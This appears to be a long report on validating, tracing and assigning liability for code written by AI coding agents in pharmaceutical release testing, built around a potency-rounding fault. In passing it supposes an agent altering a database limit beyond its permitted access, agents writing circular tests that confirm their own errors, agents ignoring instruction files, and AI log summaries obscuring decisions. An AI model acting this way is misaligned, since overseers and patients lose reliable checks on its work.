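Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative. When they used a smaller set of multipliers, three of their four example systems moved down a category. Two of the four were real AstraZeneca systems and two were hypothetical. The study does not test whether the method finds more faults than existing practice, but the team plans a 12- to 18-month trial on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. AstraZeneca funded the work, and companies that use or supply such agents have an interest in a method that gives them an orderly file to show regulators. The evidence for a gap in existing guidance is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedy, because anyone can check the mapping against the published documents.

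### Validating the output or also qualifying the tool

None of these documents specifies what a company has to prove about a coding agent. The company could validate only the software the agent produces, as it would any other custom code. It could also qualify the agent itself, by collecting evidence that the version and settings in use are fit for the programming tasks assigned to it.

The best argument for validating only the output is that the agent is no longer involved when the laboratory tests a batch, because a fixed program determines whether the batch passes. If the program handles the limits correctly and a competent reviewer finds nothing wrong in the code, who wrote it makes no difference to patients. Companies train human programmers and check their work, but they don't validate the programmers. The Purolea letter fits this position, since it requires review of the AI's output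 but not validation of the AI.

Qualifying the agent would also prove little about any one program. Even if it completed 50 trial tasks without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, nearly 30 functions in a system of 500 could be faulty, so the company would have to test the functions anyway. The evidence would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model, perhaps several times a year.

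The argument for also qualifying the tool is that companies have always based their confidence in custom software on both tests and supplier audits, which show how the developers work. A company that checks only the agent's output loses what it would learn from an audit, just as it starts to receive more code than its reviewers can read carefully. Trial tasks can also show reviewers what to look for. An agent that leaves Python's default rounding in place during a trial will probably do it again.

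Tests of the delivered code also can't show what else the agent did. An agent could deliver a correct potency check and, in the same session, change a limit in a database it should not have been able to open. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend rating an agent by everything it could reach if its controls failed, including through its passwords and network connections.

The case for assessing only the output is weakest when the agent also writes the tests, because the tests are then part of the output being assessed. In *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation*, O'Connell presents a consultant's reply to the complaint that using AI for validation is like letting students grade their own papers. The consultant says it is different because there are no subjective judgement calls. But rounding 105.05 involves no subjective judgement either, and the agent's test still confirmed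 the agent's mistake. Annex 11 already calls for a documented assessment of automated testing tools, which is a good reason to assess an agent that writes tests, even if the company does not assess one that only writes code.

Drapeau suggests a form of qualification that fits this problem better than validating a model in isolation. The company would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. It would test whether that person notices known kinds of failure under realistic time pressure, and repeat the test whenever the person, system, version or task changes. Drapeau is writing about generative AI in general, but a laboratory could easily adapt the idea by planting ten faults among an agent's changes and counting how many the reviewer finds. The result would measure the check that the company relies on. The drawback is that a laboratory with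 20 reviewers and a new model version every two months would have to run 120 tests a year.

The amount of qualification an agent needs should therefore depend on which parts of its work are independently checked. If an analyst writes the expected results for T-1 from UR-1, the test will expose the rounding fault, and the laboratory needs little more than a record of the agent's version and firm limits on its access. If the agent also supplies the expected results, the laboratory should first give it UR-1 and potency-check code that rounds halves to even, then see whether the agent's tests fail. If they pass, the agent should not supply expected results for any function that determines whether a batch reaches patients.

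## Methods for keeping AI-written code traceable (2026)

When a coding agent writes the potency check, a person or tool still has to link UR-1 to the code and the code to its test. A company can recover these links after the code is finished, have the agent record them as it writes, or keep a separate record of the agent's work. It can also have a person or model that has never seen the code check it. Researchers and software companies published versions of all these methods in 2026.

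Much of the evidence comes from people testing their own tools, and none of the evaluations took place in a regulated drug company. The agent's rounding fault makes the system accept a batch at 105.05 percent, which UR-1 requires it to reject. This fault is a useful test of what each method can catch.

### Recovering links from finished code

A recovery tool reads the requirements and the code and proposes links between them. Recall is the share of the true links that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. If a system has 100 true links and the tool proposes 200, of which 80 are true, recall is 80 percent and precision is 40 percent.

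Banerjee and colleagues compared several tools in November 2026, including three of their own. They used three Java systems with known links: eTour (tourism), iTrust (medical records) and Dronology (flying drones). Together these have 246 requirements and 987 true links among 46,822 possible pairs.

Earlier tools search for the 20 code files most similar in wording to a requirement, then ask a language model about each one. They can never recover a file that the search leaves out, and in Dronology the search missed 217 of 393 true links. Newer models can read far more text at once, so the researchers gave GPT-5 all the code with one requirement at a time and told it to risk wrong links rather than miss true ones. They also set up a debate in which one agent argues for links, another argues against them, each answers the other, and a third decides.

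| Method | Average recall | Average precision | Wrong links per true link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then GPT-5 | 42.3% | 43.6% | 1.3 |
| One agent reading all the code | 80.9% | 17.8% | 4.6 |
| Debating agents | 71.0% | 24.5% | 3.1 |

The last column is calculated from the precision. If a share p of the proposed links is true, a reviewer has to reject (1 − p)/p wrong links for each true one, or 0.822/0.178 = 4.6 for the single agent. Pooling the links from all three systems gives higher figures, 5.0 for the single agent and 3.5 for the debaters, because the tools proposed the most links in iTrust, where their precision was lowest.

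The single agent proposed 4,759 links. At one minute each, a reviewer would need 79 hours to check them, compared with 780 hours for every possible pair. The debaters' 3,062 links would take 51 hours, but the debaters missed 305 true links, while the single agent missed 199. For a release test, the extra 28 hours are probably worth it, because a wrong link takes a minute to reject, but a missed one can keep a test out of the retest set without anyone noticing. This assumes that the reviewer still pays attention after rejecting five links in a row, and people have done badly at correcting machine-made matrices before.

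How programmers write the code affects the results. The single agent relied heavily on comments and file names, so it was vulnerable to errors in eTour's comments, some of which were mistranslated. One comment describes the opposite of what the code does. A search tool is less affected, because it needs only the right words to appear. Coding agents can easily comment every function, which should help link recovery, but if a comment describes what the agent intended, the tool may link the code to a requirement it doesn't implement. Large files are also a problem. With a more cautious prompt, the single agent missed a file in which only 30 of 281 lines concerned the requirement.

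The results may not carry over to other programming languages, and newer models may do better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5. But all three systems are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

For the levothyroxine system, a recovery tool would probably link UR-1 to the file with the agent's rounding function. The link would be correct, because the system implements UR-1 in that function, but the fault would remain. Recovery is more useful for finding code that nobody linked, such as a copy of the rounding function in a stability report.

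### Requirements as part of the code

Links are less likely to decay if they are part of the code. Schlathölter proposes generating a small code element for each requirement in the company's requirements tool. The rounding function and its test then refer to UR-1 by name, like any other program element. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects names that don't exist, so code that still refers to a deleted requirement will fail to build. Programmers see warnings for a set period first, so they have time to respond.

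The method, called ReqToCode, also compares the date a requirement last changed with the date of the last commit to its code. This would have helped laboratories in 2007. Once a company had entered the tighter potency limits in UR-1, the tool would have reported that the limit check was older than its requirement.

The compiler checks only that the requirement exists. Schlathölter acknowledges that code can refer to a requirement without implementing it correctly, and that the tool can't detect when a programmer leaves out the reference. The agent's rounding function would refer to UR-1 and build without a warning. The laboratory would also need an extra checking tool, because Python doesn't normally check names before a program runs. Schlathölter offers a worked example but no experiment. A working version, Ariadne, supports Java, C and C++, and its developers use it to trace its own requirements.

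*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested a simpler method that works in Python. The model adds a comment to every non-trivial line, citing the number of the requirement it serves. A short program then lists any cited numbers that are missing from the specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code for 20 tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50. The models did each task in three separate sessions under each of four conditions, only one of which required citations, producing 840 implementations.

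Panda planted unrequested additions in the code, such as an extra function or an unauthorised software library. The program detected 86.4 percent of them in Claude's code and 88.0 percent in GLM's, with no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered code. The detection rate was zero in the three conditions without citations.

The study shows that a program can find nonexistent requirement numbers, but not how often agents invent them. The planted lines were easy to find, since Panda had them cite numbers, such as REQ-099.1.1, that no specification contained. The zeros also follow from the design, because the program had no citations to read. An agent that added a manual override to the levothyroxine system would more likely cite a real requirement about potency limits, or cite nothing. The program missed planted lines that had no citation, and Panda suggests a further check for these.

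Citations also made the code less consistent. Panda compared programs written for the same task in separate sessions, after removing the comments. With citations, average similarity (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.745 to 0.535 for Claude and from 0.644 to 0.510 for GLM. All the programs passed their functional tests, so the inconsistency matters mainly to a company that regenerates its code for each release and has to review the differences.

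In the levothyroxine system, the line that rounds 105.05 to 105.0 would cite UR-1. The number exists, so the program would find nothing wrong.

### Using links to find missing work

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses trace links to direct AI agents while they are still working. Four of its five agents rewrite the requirement in a standard form, design the software, write the code and test it. The fifth builds a graph that connects each condition and step in the requirement to elements of the design, and those elements to code files. Conditions with no matching design element go back to the designer agent, and design elements with no code go back to the developer agent. The agents have up to three rounds to repair the gaps.

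The motivating example comes from ChatDev, an older system that wrote code for a tourism agency but left out the condition that the agency must be logged in. In a graph, that condition should appear without a link.

The researchers tested their system on 125 use cases, which are structured descriptions of what a user does and how the software responds. These came from eTour and SMOS, a system for education. A language model wrote 2,141 tests from the use cases and the existing code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the success rates were:

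| | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | 53.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| SMOS | 56.8% | 24.7% | 12.9% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceDev's rates were lower, at 47.2 and 44.8 percent, but still more than twice those of the other two systems. Chen and colleagues then removed one agent at a time, using eTour and DeepSeek. Without the graph agent, the share of required behaviour that the code appeared to implement fell from 54.8 to 39.9 percent. Without the testing agent, the success rate fell from 47.2 to 13.9 percent. This suggests that links mainly help agents notice missing functions, while tests do more to make the functions work. But removing an agent also removes its rounds of correction, so fewer attempts may explain some of the difference.

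The researchers built the system they tested, and its code still failed nearly half of the tests. They also kept only the tests that passed on the existing code, so they would have discarded any test that exposed a fault in that code.

The graph would probably show nothing wrong with the potency check. It would connect the rounding rule to a rounding function and the function to its file. The graph doesn't include tests, and the testing agent reads the code before writing them, so the agent could produce the same circular T-1. The graph might help if the company wrote "halves round up" as a separate step in the requirement. A design that mentioned only "one decimal place" might then leave that step without a link, and the designer would have to deal with the missing link before anyone wrote code.

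### An audit record with human gates

In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) have agents produce the whole validation file and require human approval at two points. One agent turns an engineer's request into numbered requirements with acceptance criteria, and a person approves them before coding starts. Other agents write the code and tests, run the tests and record the reasons for each decision. A person then approves the result before release.

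Koch and Wellbrock tried their method on about 500 lines of Python that operate a logic analyser, which records electronic signals. The project had 8 requirements and 54 tests. They worked in two rounds, first with Gemini 1.5 Pro and then with Claude Opus 4.6, and a person wrote only six prompts in each. The agents produced the requirements, a trace matrix, a test log, a risk register, a record of decisions and a validation summary.

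Koch and Wellbrock estimate that this costs 10 to 50 times less than conventional work. They compare about four hours of an engineer's time per round with a cost model's estimate of 104 hours, which nobody checked by building the system conventionally. Four hours for 8 requirements is half an hour each, so a laboratory system with 500 requirements would need 250 hours per round if the work grew in proportion. Koch and Wellbrock match their documents to GAMP's category 5 but do not report that an outside auditor has agreed.

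The approval before coding is a good opportunity to prevent the rounding fault. An analyst who reads "round to one decimal place" may ask how to round halves, and correcting the requirement then takes a minute. An engineer who has never worked in a drug laboratory may approve it without asking.

### Signed records of the agent's work

Kainan and Hershman propose keeping evidence of how each change was made. A program attached to the coding agent saves the instructions, replies and tool calls from every session. When someone commits the code, the program signs a statement that identifies the commit, the session logs and the person responsible. The statement can also list the model, the tools, the documents supplied to the agent and any human reviewers. It includes a digest of each log, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone edits the log, the digest no longer matches.

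A separate system checks the statement before release and blocks the change if the evidence is missing or altered. It can easily check whether the company has approved the model and whether the statement names a reviewer. Another language model might have to read the log to judge whether the agent stayed on its task, and that model could be wrong.

These checks would not detect that the code accepts 105.05, but they could detect the cause, which is that the agent never had access to the text of UR-1. A company could require every commit linked to UR-1 to list the current version of UR-1 among the documents supplied to the agent. The release system would then block the potency check, even if nobody had thought about rounding. Code from an agent that received UR-1 but ignored it would pass, though the session log could still show the circular test.

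The records would also help after someone discovers a problem. If a company learned that one model version often leaves Python's default rounding in place, it could list and recheck every commit that used that version.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statement since it was signed, but the statement may still be false or incomplete, and it will omit any session that the program failed to capture. Signed statements can also be deleted. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them. A company would also have to keep passwords out of the logs.

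### Instruction files

Developers can also give an agent standing rules in a text file that it reads at the start of each session. PharmaLedger Association's *GxP.MD specification* (2026) defines such a file for pharmaceutical and life-science software. The agent must tag its code with the relevant requirement, specification and risk level, and tag its tests similarly. Automatic checks look for these tags before a commit, and further checks apply before the company merges the change or releases the software. By default, the team also produces a trace matrix and a list of gaps in every sprint (a development cycle, usually a few weeks long).

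The depth of testing depends on risk. A company can change the default settings:

| Risk | Minimum test coverage | Qualification tests | Human or peer review required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | IQ, OQ and PQ | Yes |
| Medium | 80% | OQ and PQ | No |
| Low | 60% | OQ | No |

For simple features of medium or low risk, the specification consists of the short description in the tag and the code itself. This saves paperwork, but it also removes the comparison that verification depends on, because code can hardly fail to meet a specification that includes it.

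The agent also assesses the risk of the part it is changing. Suppose it rates the moisture report as medium risk and edits the rounding function for that report. Under the default settings, nobody has to review the change, even though the potency check uses the same function. It would be safer if a person assigned the risk levels and shared code took the highest level of any function that uses it.

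If the agent correctly rates the potency check as high risk, a reviewer has a chance to find the rounding fault. The tags and the coverage threshold would not reveal it, because the circular test T-1 could have all the right tags and run every line of the check.

### The nuclear case

An instruction file has had a more practical trial at Idaho National Laboratory. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to extend TMAP8, which simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion energy systems. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, an American quality standard for nuclear facilities that, like GMP, emphasises documented procedures and traceability.

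The instruction file required the agents to ask for an issue number before starting, so that every change could be traced to a recorded purpose. The team stored the session logs with the code. Under the team's rules, the person directing the agent is the author and is responsible for the change. A different person has to verify it, and a review by another agent does not count.

The agents built two cases that compare TMAP8's calculations with published measurements. One such task took about six hours, whereas an experienced developer had previously needed four to five days for a comparable case. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

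They also found that agents sometimes ignored the instruction file during long sessions, which is a good reason for a drug company not to rely on instructions alone. They recommend enforcing essential rules with small programs that run automatically at each commit and can reject it, for example when the session log is missing. AI-written summaries of the logs were also unreliable because they shortened or obscured important decisions, so an inspector would need access to the original log.

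Bhave and colleagues see little value in making the agent itself a configuration item, a component that a project identifies by version and changes only under formal control. Their reason is that the same version of a model can give different answers to the same request. They still suggest recording the version used for each commit.

Their argument is convincing if the purpose is to reproduce the code. But controlling versions also lets a company test a new model before programmers start using it, which matters most if the agent supplies expected results for release tests.

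None of the automatic rules in this case would detect a wrong rounding method. The required human review might, if the reviewer compares the code with UR-1 and not only with the agent's description.

### Tests by someone who has not seen the code

The most direct way to catch the rounding fault is to have an analyst write the test from UR-1 without seeing the agent's code. The expected verdict at 105.05 is then "reject", and the agent's code fails the test.

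A separate model can do the same job. In Koch and Wellbrock's method, the agent that writes the tests starts a new session and receives only the requirements. The agent that runs the tests also does not see the coding agent's conversation. In the second round of their trial, the checking agent reported ten problems, six of them major, including missing input checks and references to functions that had changed. The coding agent corrected all the major ones, and the software then passed all 54 tests.

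The final pass rate is weak evidence that the checks were useful, because the agents were supposed to correct the code until it passed. The ten problems are better evidence. But Koch and Wellbrock did not have another agent write tests while looking at the code, so the trial can't show how much the separation contributed. They also did not plant faults to see how many the tests would find. The earlier study of ten real bugs, in which models wrote expected results from business requirements alone, supports the idea more directly, though it was also small.

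Independence does not help if the tester chooses the wrong inputs. Between 90.00 and 110.00 percent there are 2,001 results with two decimal places, and the agent's code gives the wrong verdict for only one of them, 105.05. A tester who picked 100 results at random would have about a 5 percent chance of including it, while an analyst who tests the boundaries would include it. Because the function is so small, a computer could also test all 2,001 values in well under a second against the analyst's one-line rule, which accepts results from 94.95 to 105.04 and rejects all others.

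The tester can also make the same mistake as the programmer. A model that calculates the expected result with Python's default decimal rounding will write "accept" at 105.05 even if it hasn't seen the code. Bhave and colleagues warn about this kind of shared failure when similar models write both the software and its tests.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model misreads 4 percent of a system's 500 requirements and so writes 20 faulty functions. If an unrelated tester independently misreads 4 percent too, but otherwise writes perfect tests, fewer than one of the 20 faults would survive on average. If a second copy of the same model writes the tests and makes exactly the same mistakes, all 20 would survive. The result for two sessions of one model will fall between these extremes. For functions that decide whether a batch reaches patients, a person should therefore supply the expected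 results for boundary values, even if a model writes the rest of the test.

### Proof against a formal specification

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those nobody chose to test. The proof requires a formal specification, which states in mathematical terms what the program must do. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof that the code meets the specification. An agent can write the proof without anyone having to trust it, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

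Suppose the system stores potency as a whole number of hundredths of a percent, h, so that 105.05 percent is 10505. Rounding to tenths with halves up gives

r = ⌊(h + 5)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The system must accept the batch exactly when 950 ≤ r ≤ 1050. The lower limit requires h + 5 to be at least 9500, so h is at least 9495. The upper limit requires h + 5 to be less than 10510, so h is at most 10504. The specification therefore means that the system accepts a batch if, and only if,

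9495 ≤ h ≤ 10504.

The agent's code violates the specification by accepting 10505, so no valid proof that the code meets it can exist. Formal verification would therefore catch the rounding fault even if nobody thought to test that value. Koch and Wellbrock did not use formal verification in their trial, but they list it as future work.

The result depends on who wrote the formula and what they knew. If the agent had translated the developer's incomplete request into mathematics, it might have specified rounding halves to the nearest even digit. The checker would then have accepted a proof that the faulty code was correct. The same would happen if the formula used the old potency limits of 90 and 110 percent. The system would still pass weak tablets, even though the validation file contained a complete trace and a valid proof.

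A correct formula can also leave out a step of the calculation. The one above starts with a result in hundredths, but the laboratory's calculation may produce more decimals. If the system first rounds 94.949 to 94.95, h is 9495 and the batch wrongly passes. The proof is valid for every h, but it doesn't cover the rounding that produced h. To cover the rounding, the specification has to start with the unrounded result.

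Bhave and colleagues encountered a similar problem without using formal proof. An agent implemented a published model of how tritium escapes from a ceramic material, but left out a term for the disappearance of defects, a point on which the paper was ambiguous. As a result, the simulation overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Automatic checks alone did not find the error. Human reviewers found it with the help of further testing, because they knew how the material should behave. A formal proof would also have missed the error if it had compared the code with an equation that lacked the same term.

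The laboratory can check its formula in much the same way. Before showing the formula to the analysts, the developer can ask them whether they would accept results of 94.94, 94.949, 94.95, 105.04 and 105.05 percent, then compare their answers with the formula's. Any disagreement means either the analysts or the formula is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. This takes a few minutes, and a reviewer can understand "accept from 94.95 to 105.04" far more easily than the code. The method works well for calculations and limits, but not for requirements that people carry out, such as UR-4's second check of the sample weight.

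## Who is liable when the software fails, and what the trace record proves

A drug company whose release test lets a bad batch through may face three kinds of claim. Regulators can act because the company broke the manufacturing rules, injured patients can seek compensation, and the company and its suppliers can bring contract claims against each other. These claims depend on different facts, so a validation file that matters a lot to an inspector may hardly affect a patient's case.

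### Regulatory liability without injury or intent

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is adulterated if the methods or controls used in its manufacture do not conform to GMP. If the levothyroxine laboratory released 40 batches using unvalidated software, the FDA could treat all 40 as adulterated even if every batch measured 100 percent. Shipping an adulterated drug to another state is a crime, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent to break the law for a first offence.

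The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Park* (1975) that this liability reaches executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and again when they returned some months later. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. But the FDA had already told him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to know that the arrangement was not working. A jury convicted him, he was fined $250, and the Court upheld the conviction.

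The prosecution had to show only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive can argue in defense that they had no power to prevent the violation. The Court demanded a very high standard of foresight and vigilance, but not what is "objectively impossible".

Park's case concerned food, but the same Act covers drugs. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to three years if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or has an earlier conviction. Such prosecutions are rare, and a single batch at 105.05 percent would be unlikely to lead to one. An inspection finding, a recall or a warning letter is much more likely.

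The Philadelphia warning is the part of *Park* most relevant to coding agents. An executive who knows from an audit that the company's agent tends to leave default rounding in place would struggle to argue that relying on the agent was reasonable. No court appears to have applied *Park* to agent-written code.

### What an injured patient has to prove

In the United States, a patient would sue under state law, because the federal Act does not let private individuals enforce it. Many states hold a manufacturer liable for a product that departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful.

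The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, also imposes liability without fault. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Careful validation is therefore no defence in itself. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Only natural persons can claim, so a drug company cannot use the directive to recover the cost of a recall from its software supplier.

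A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Validation tests "fitness for use", which the directive expressly rejects as the measure of a defect. A leaflet that lists heart rhythm disturbances as a side effect does not make an over-strength tablet safe. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That would help a patient who has swallowed all the tablets, if the company still has samples from the batch.

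Patients rarely know how a company made a medicine. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. These documents could include a trace matrix.

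The directive also tells courts to presume some facts, unless the defendant disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes | The product is defective |
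| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The legislators give the link between a medicine and an illness as an example of something that may be excessively difficult to prove.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, or that obeying a legal requirement caused it. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant to this last defence. None of these defences would help with the batch at 105.05 percent, because the laboratory had measured the excess before release.

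Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. EU GMP rules require companies to keep batch records for one year after the batch expires or five years after it is certified, whichever is longer. A company that deletes its software evidence on the same schedule could have to defend a claim without it.

### Where and when the directive applies

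The EU Product Liability Directive originally covered products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December. Tablets already on the market remain under the old rules, so a company could release one batch under the old law and the next under the new one, with the same software and the same fault.

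Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Another twelve states had drafts and seven had taken early steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag adopted it on 8 October and the law gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

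A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. In a state that misses the deadline, a patient would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect liability for medicines. Finland does not allow manufacturers to argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and Hungary limits this defence for medicines that patients take as instructed. The directive leaves in place any special liability system that a state already had in July 1985.

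Germany has such a system in its Medicines Act, which makes drug companies liable without fault when the Act's conditions are met. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill behind the new law, leaves injuries from authorised human medicines to that Act. A German levothyroxine patient would therefore normally claim under the Medicines Act, and the new presumptions in the product liability law would not apply.

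### The medicine and the software as separate products

The directive counts software as a product whether a customer installs it, uses it over the internet or buys it inside a machine. A company that sells laboratory software is therefore a manufacturer. It can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, because it still controls the product.

When a tablet harms a patient, the obvious defendant is the drug company that made it, whoever wrote the release software. The software supplier would be liable as the maker of a component only if its software were integrated into the tablet or connected to it, and release-testing software is neither.

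A patient could still argue that the software is itself a defective product and caused the injury. The directive gives this argument some support, because it requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. EU legislators had products such as smoke alarms in mind, and a potency check has a similar purpose. The supplier would probably reply that an excess of hormone caused the injury and that its software only failed to stop the tablets. No court has decided which view is right. In Germany, the patient may be unable to make this argument, because the bill, read literally, excludes the entire product liability law when a medicine covered by the Medicines Act injures someone. That would also rule out a claim against the software supplier under that law.

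A drug company that writes software for itself could count as a manufacturer under the directive. The definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use", and it covers products that enter service without being sold. Both parts could apply to a laboratory that builds its own potency check. Januschewsky believes that a business does not become a manufacturer merely by using software internally. That is plausible for an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot, but it applies less clearly to a laboratory that develops the software it uses.

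This would usually make little practical difference to the drug company, since it is already liable for the tablets. It would matter more if a corporate group's software subsidiary wrote the check for several factories, because a patient might then have a second company to sue.

### Contracts and the AI vendor's terms

A drug company that recalls a batch loses money on the tablets, the investigation and perhaps months of production. Its contract with the software supplier mainly determines whether it can recover any of this money. The contract might require the supplier to meet UR-1, keep test records and allow audits, or it might limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. Regulators expect companies to have contracts with their suppliers, but a contract does not transfer the company's duties under GMP.

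A contract also cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured patient under the directive. A company that has paid a patient may try to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part, and their contract can affect that claim. The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small or very small firm's software into its product to agree in advance not to recover the money from that firm.

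The contract for a coding agent is likely to favour the vendor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently recorded how each document dealt with ownership, responsibility, data and delegated work. Vendors typically gave users the rights to the code and made them responsible for checking it.

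GitHub's terms for Copilot hold users fully responsible for its suggestions. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains ask users to cover the vendor's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of what the user paid and $100. If a team paid $2,400 under such terms and then lost $2 million recalling a batch, it could recover at most $2,400, or 0.12 percent of the loss.

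A drug company would not normally buy an agent on consumer terms, and the study covers little of what a large customer can negotiate. OpenAI, for example, protects business customers against some claims over the model's output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features. Even so, few vendors would want to accept liability for a release test they have never seen.

OpenAI's terms also forbid users from presenting its output as human-written. A validation file that names a developer as the only author of code written by an AI agent could breach those terms and mislead an inspector.

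Treude argues that these documents treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user supervised them. Regulators have taken much the same position. The FDA held Purolea responsible for documents its AI agents had written. The drug company answers to the regulator and the patient for the potency check, and it can seldom pass much of the cost of a failure to the AI vendor.

The EU directive might give the patient a way around the contract, since it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But under the directive, information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product. A coding agent is software but delivers source code, so a patient suing the vendor would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that the defect led to the injury, despite the company's review, testing and decision to install the code. No court has ruled on such a claim,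 and new legislation may not settle the matter soon. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

### What a trace record can prove

If the company has to produce its file for UR-1, authentic records made at the time of the work can show that somebody considered the risk of releasing a batch outside its limits. They can also show that T-1 passed on a particular version of the code, and that a named person approved the result before the laboratory used the software.

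These facts can matter a great deal, even though they do not prove that the test was good or that the approver read it. An executive who wants to show foresight and vigilance needs evidence of a working system, and a company accused of negligence needs evidence of care. The evidence is much less convincing if the company created the links after the patient complained.

Trace records can also hurt the company. Suppose a developer opens an issue in March that reads "Check rounding at 105.05 against UR-1", and a manager marks it as low priority. The company releases the batch in May. The issue shows that the company knew about the possible fault before the release. A patient would not need to prove this knowledge to win a no-fault claim, but it would support a claim for negligence. In some US states, it could also help justify punitive damages, which punish a defendant for conscious disregard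 of a risk. An empty cell in the trace matrix is weaker evidence of knowledge, though it is hard to explain if somebody signed the matrix.

Agents produce more of this material than people do. A court may order the company to hand over any agent session logs it keeps, and these might reveal a circular test. Reed Smith adds that in many member states a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so a court might order their disclosure too.

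Keeping fewer records would be a mistake in a regulated industry, because missing validation records can themselves violate GMP and withholding evidence can lead a court to presume a defect. It is usually safer to record a gap, who assessed it and when somebody fixed it. The March issue would have been good evidence for the company if the developer had tested 105.05 that week and corrected the code.

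### Traceability and justification

A company can have a complete record of how it reached a release decision even if the evidence did not support that decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) makes this distinction for AI systems moving from testing to live use. Provenance is where something came from, traceability is how the pieces relate, and justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time was good enough for the release. Of these, only the question of justifiability can be answered "no". Traceability supplies the records for this check, and Azarang does not argue against it.

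The paper begins with a real release that passed its automatic checks even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen of the build's evidence records. The records could show that tests had passed, but not which version of the software had been tested.

Accepting a tool's default settings can easily create such gaps. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 20 platforms that build and release software. By default, thirteen record who approved a release, but only five record a digest of the software. It is therefore easier to prove who approved a release than exactly which software they approved. AI models did the grading under Azarang's supervision, and the survey did not examine the records of working drug companies.

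Azarang sets four conditions for a justified release. The software in use must be the version the company tested. Its settings and any AI model must also be the same as in the tested version. The evidence must come from that version. The approval must cover that version, come from someone with the authority to give it, and be in the right order relative to the evidence. For a fixed program like the potency check, ordinary version records are enough to meet the condition on settings and models.

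The agent's faulty potency check could meet all four conditions. The laboratory tested the version it installed, T-1 passed on that version, and an authorised reviewer then approved it. Azarang's method does not cover whether the reviewer thought about the evidence, and none of the four conditions concerns where an expected result came from. A drug company would also need to require that the expected results for T-1 come from UR-1 and not from the code. Otherwise, a release can be traceable and pass every check on the records without good justification.

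### One batch at 105.05 percent

Suppose the system accepts a batch at 105.05 percent, and a patient who takes the tablets develops a heart rhythm disturbance. The patient lives in a member state that has adopted the directive and has no special system for medicines. The same potency limits apply there, and the tablets went on the market after 8 December.

The patient can prove the excess from the batch record, which contains both the measured result and the limit. A court would probably find the tablets defective, although no court has decided whether exceeding a potency limit by so little is enough. The trace matrix is barely relevant to this point.

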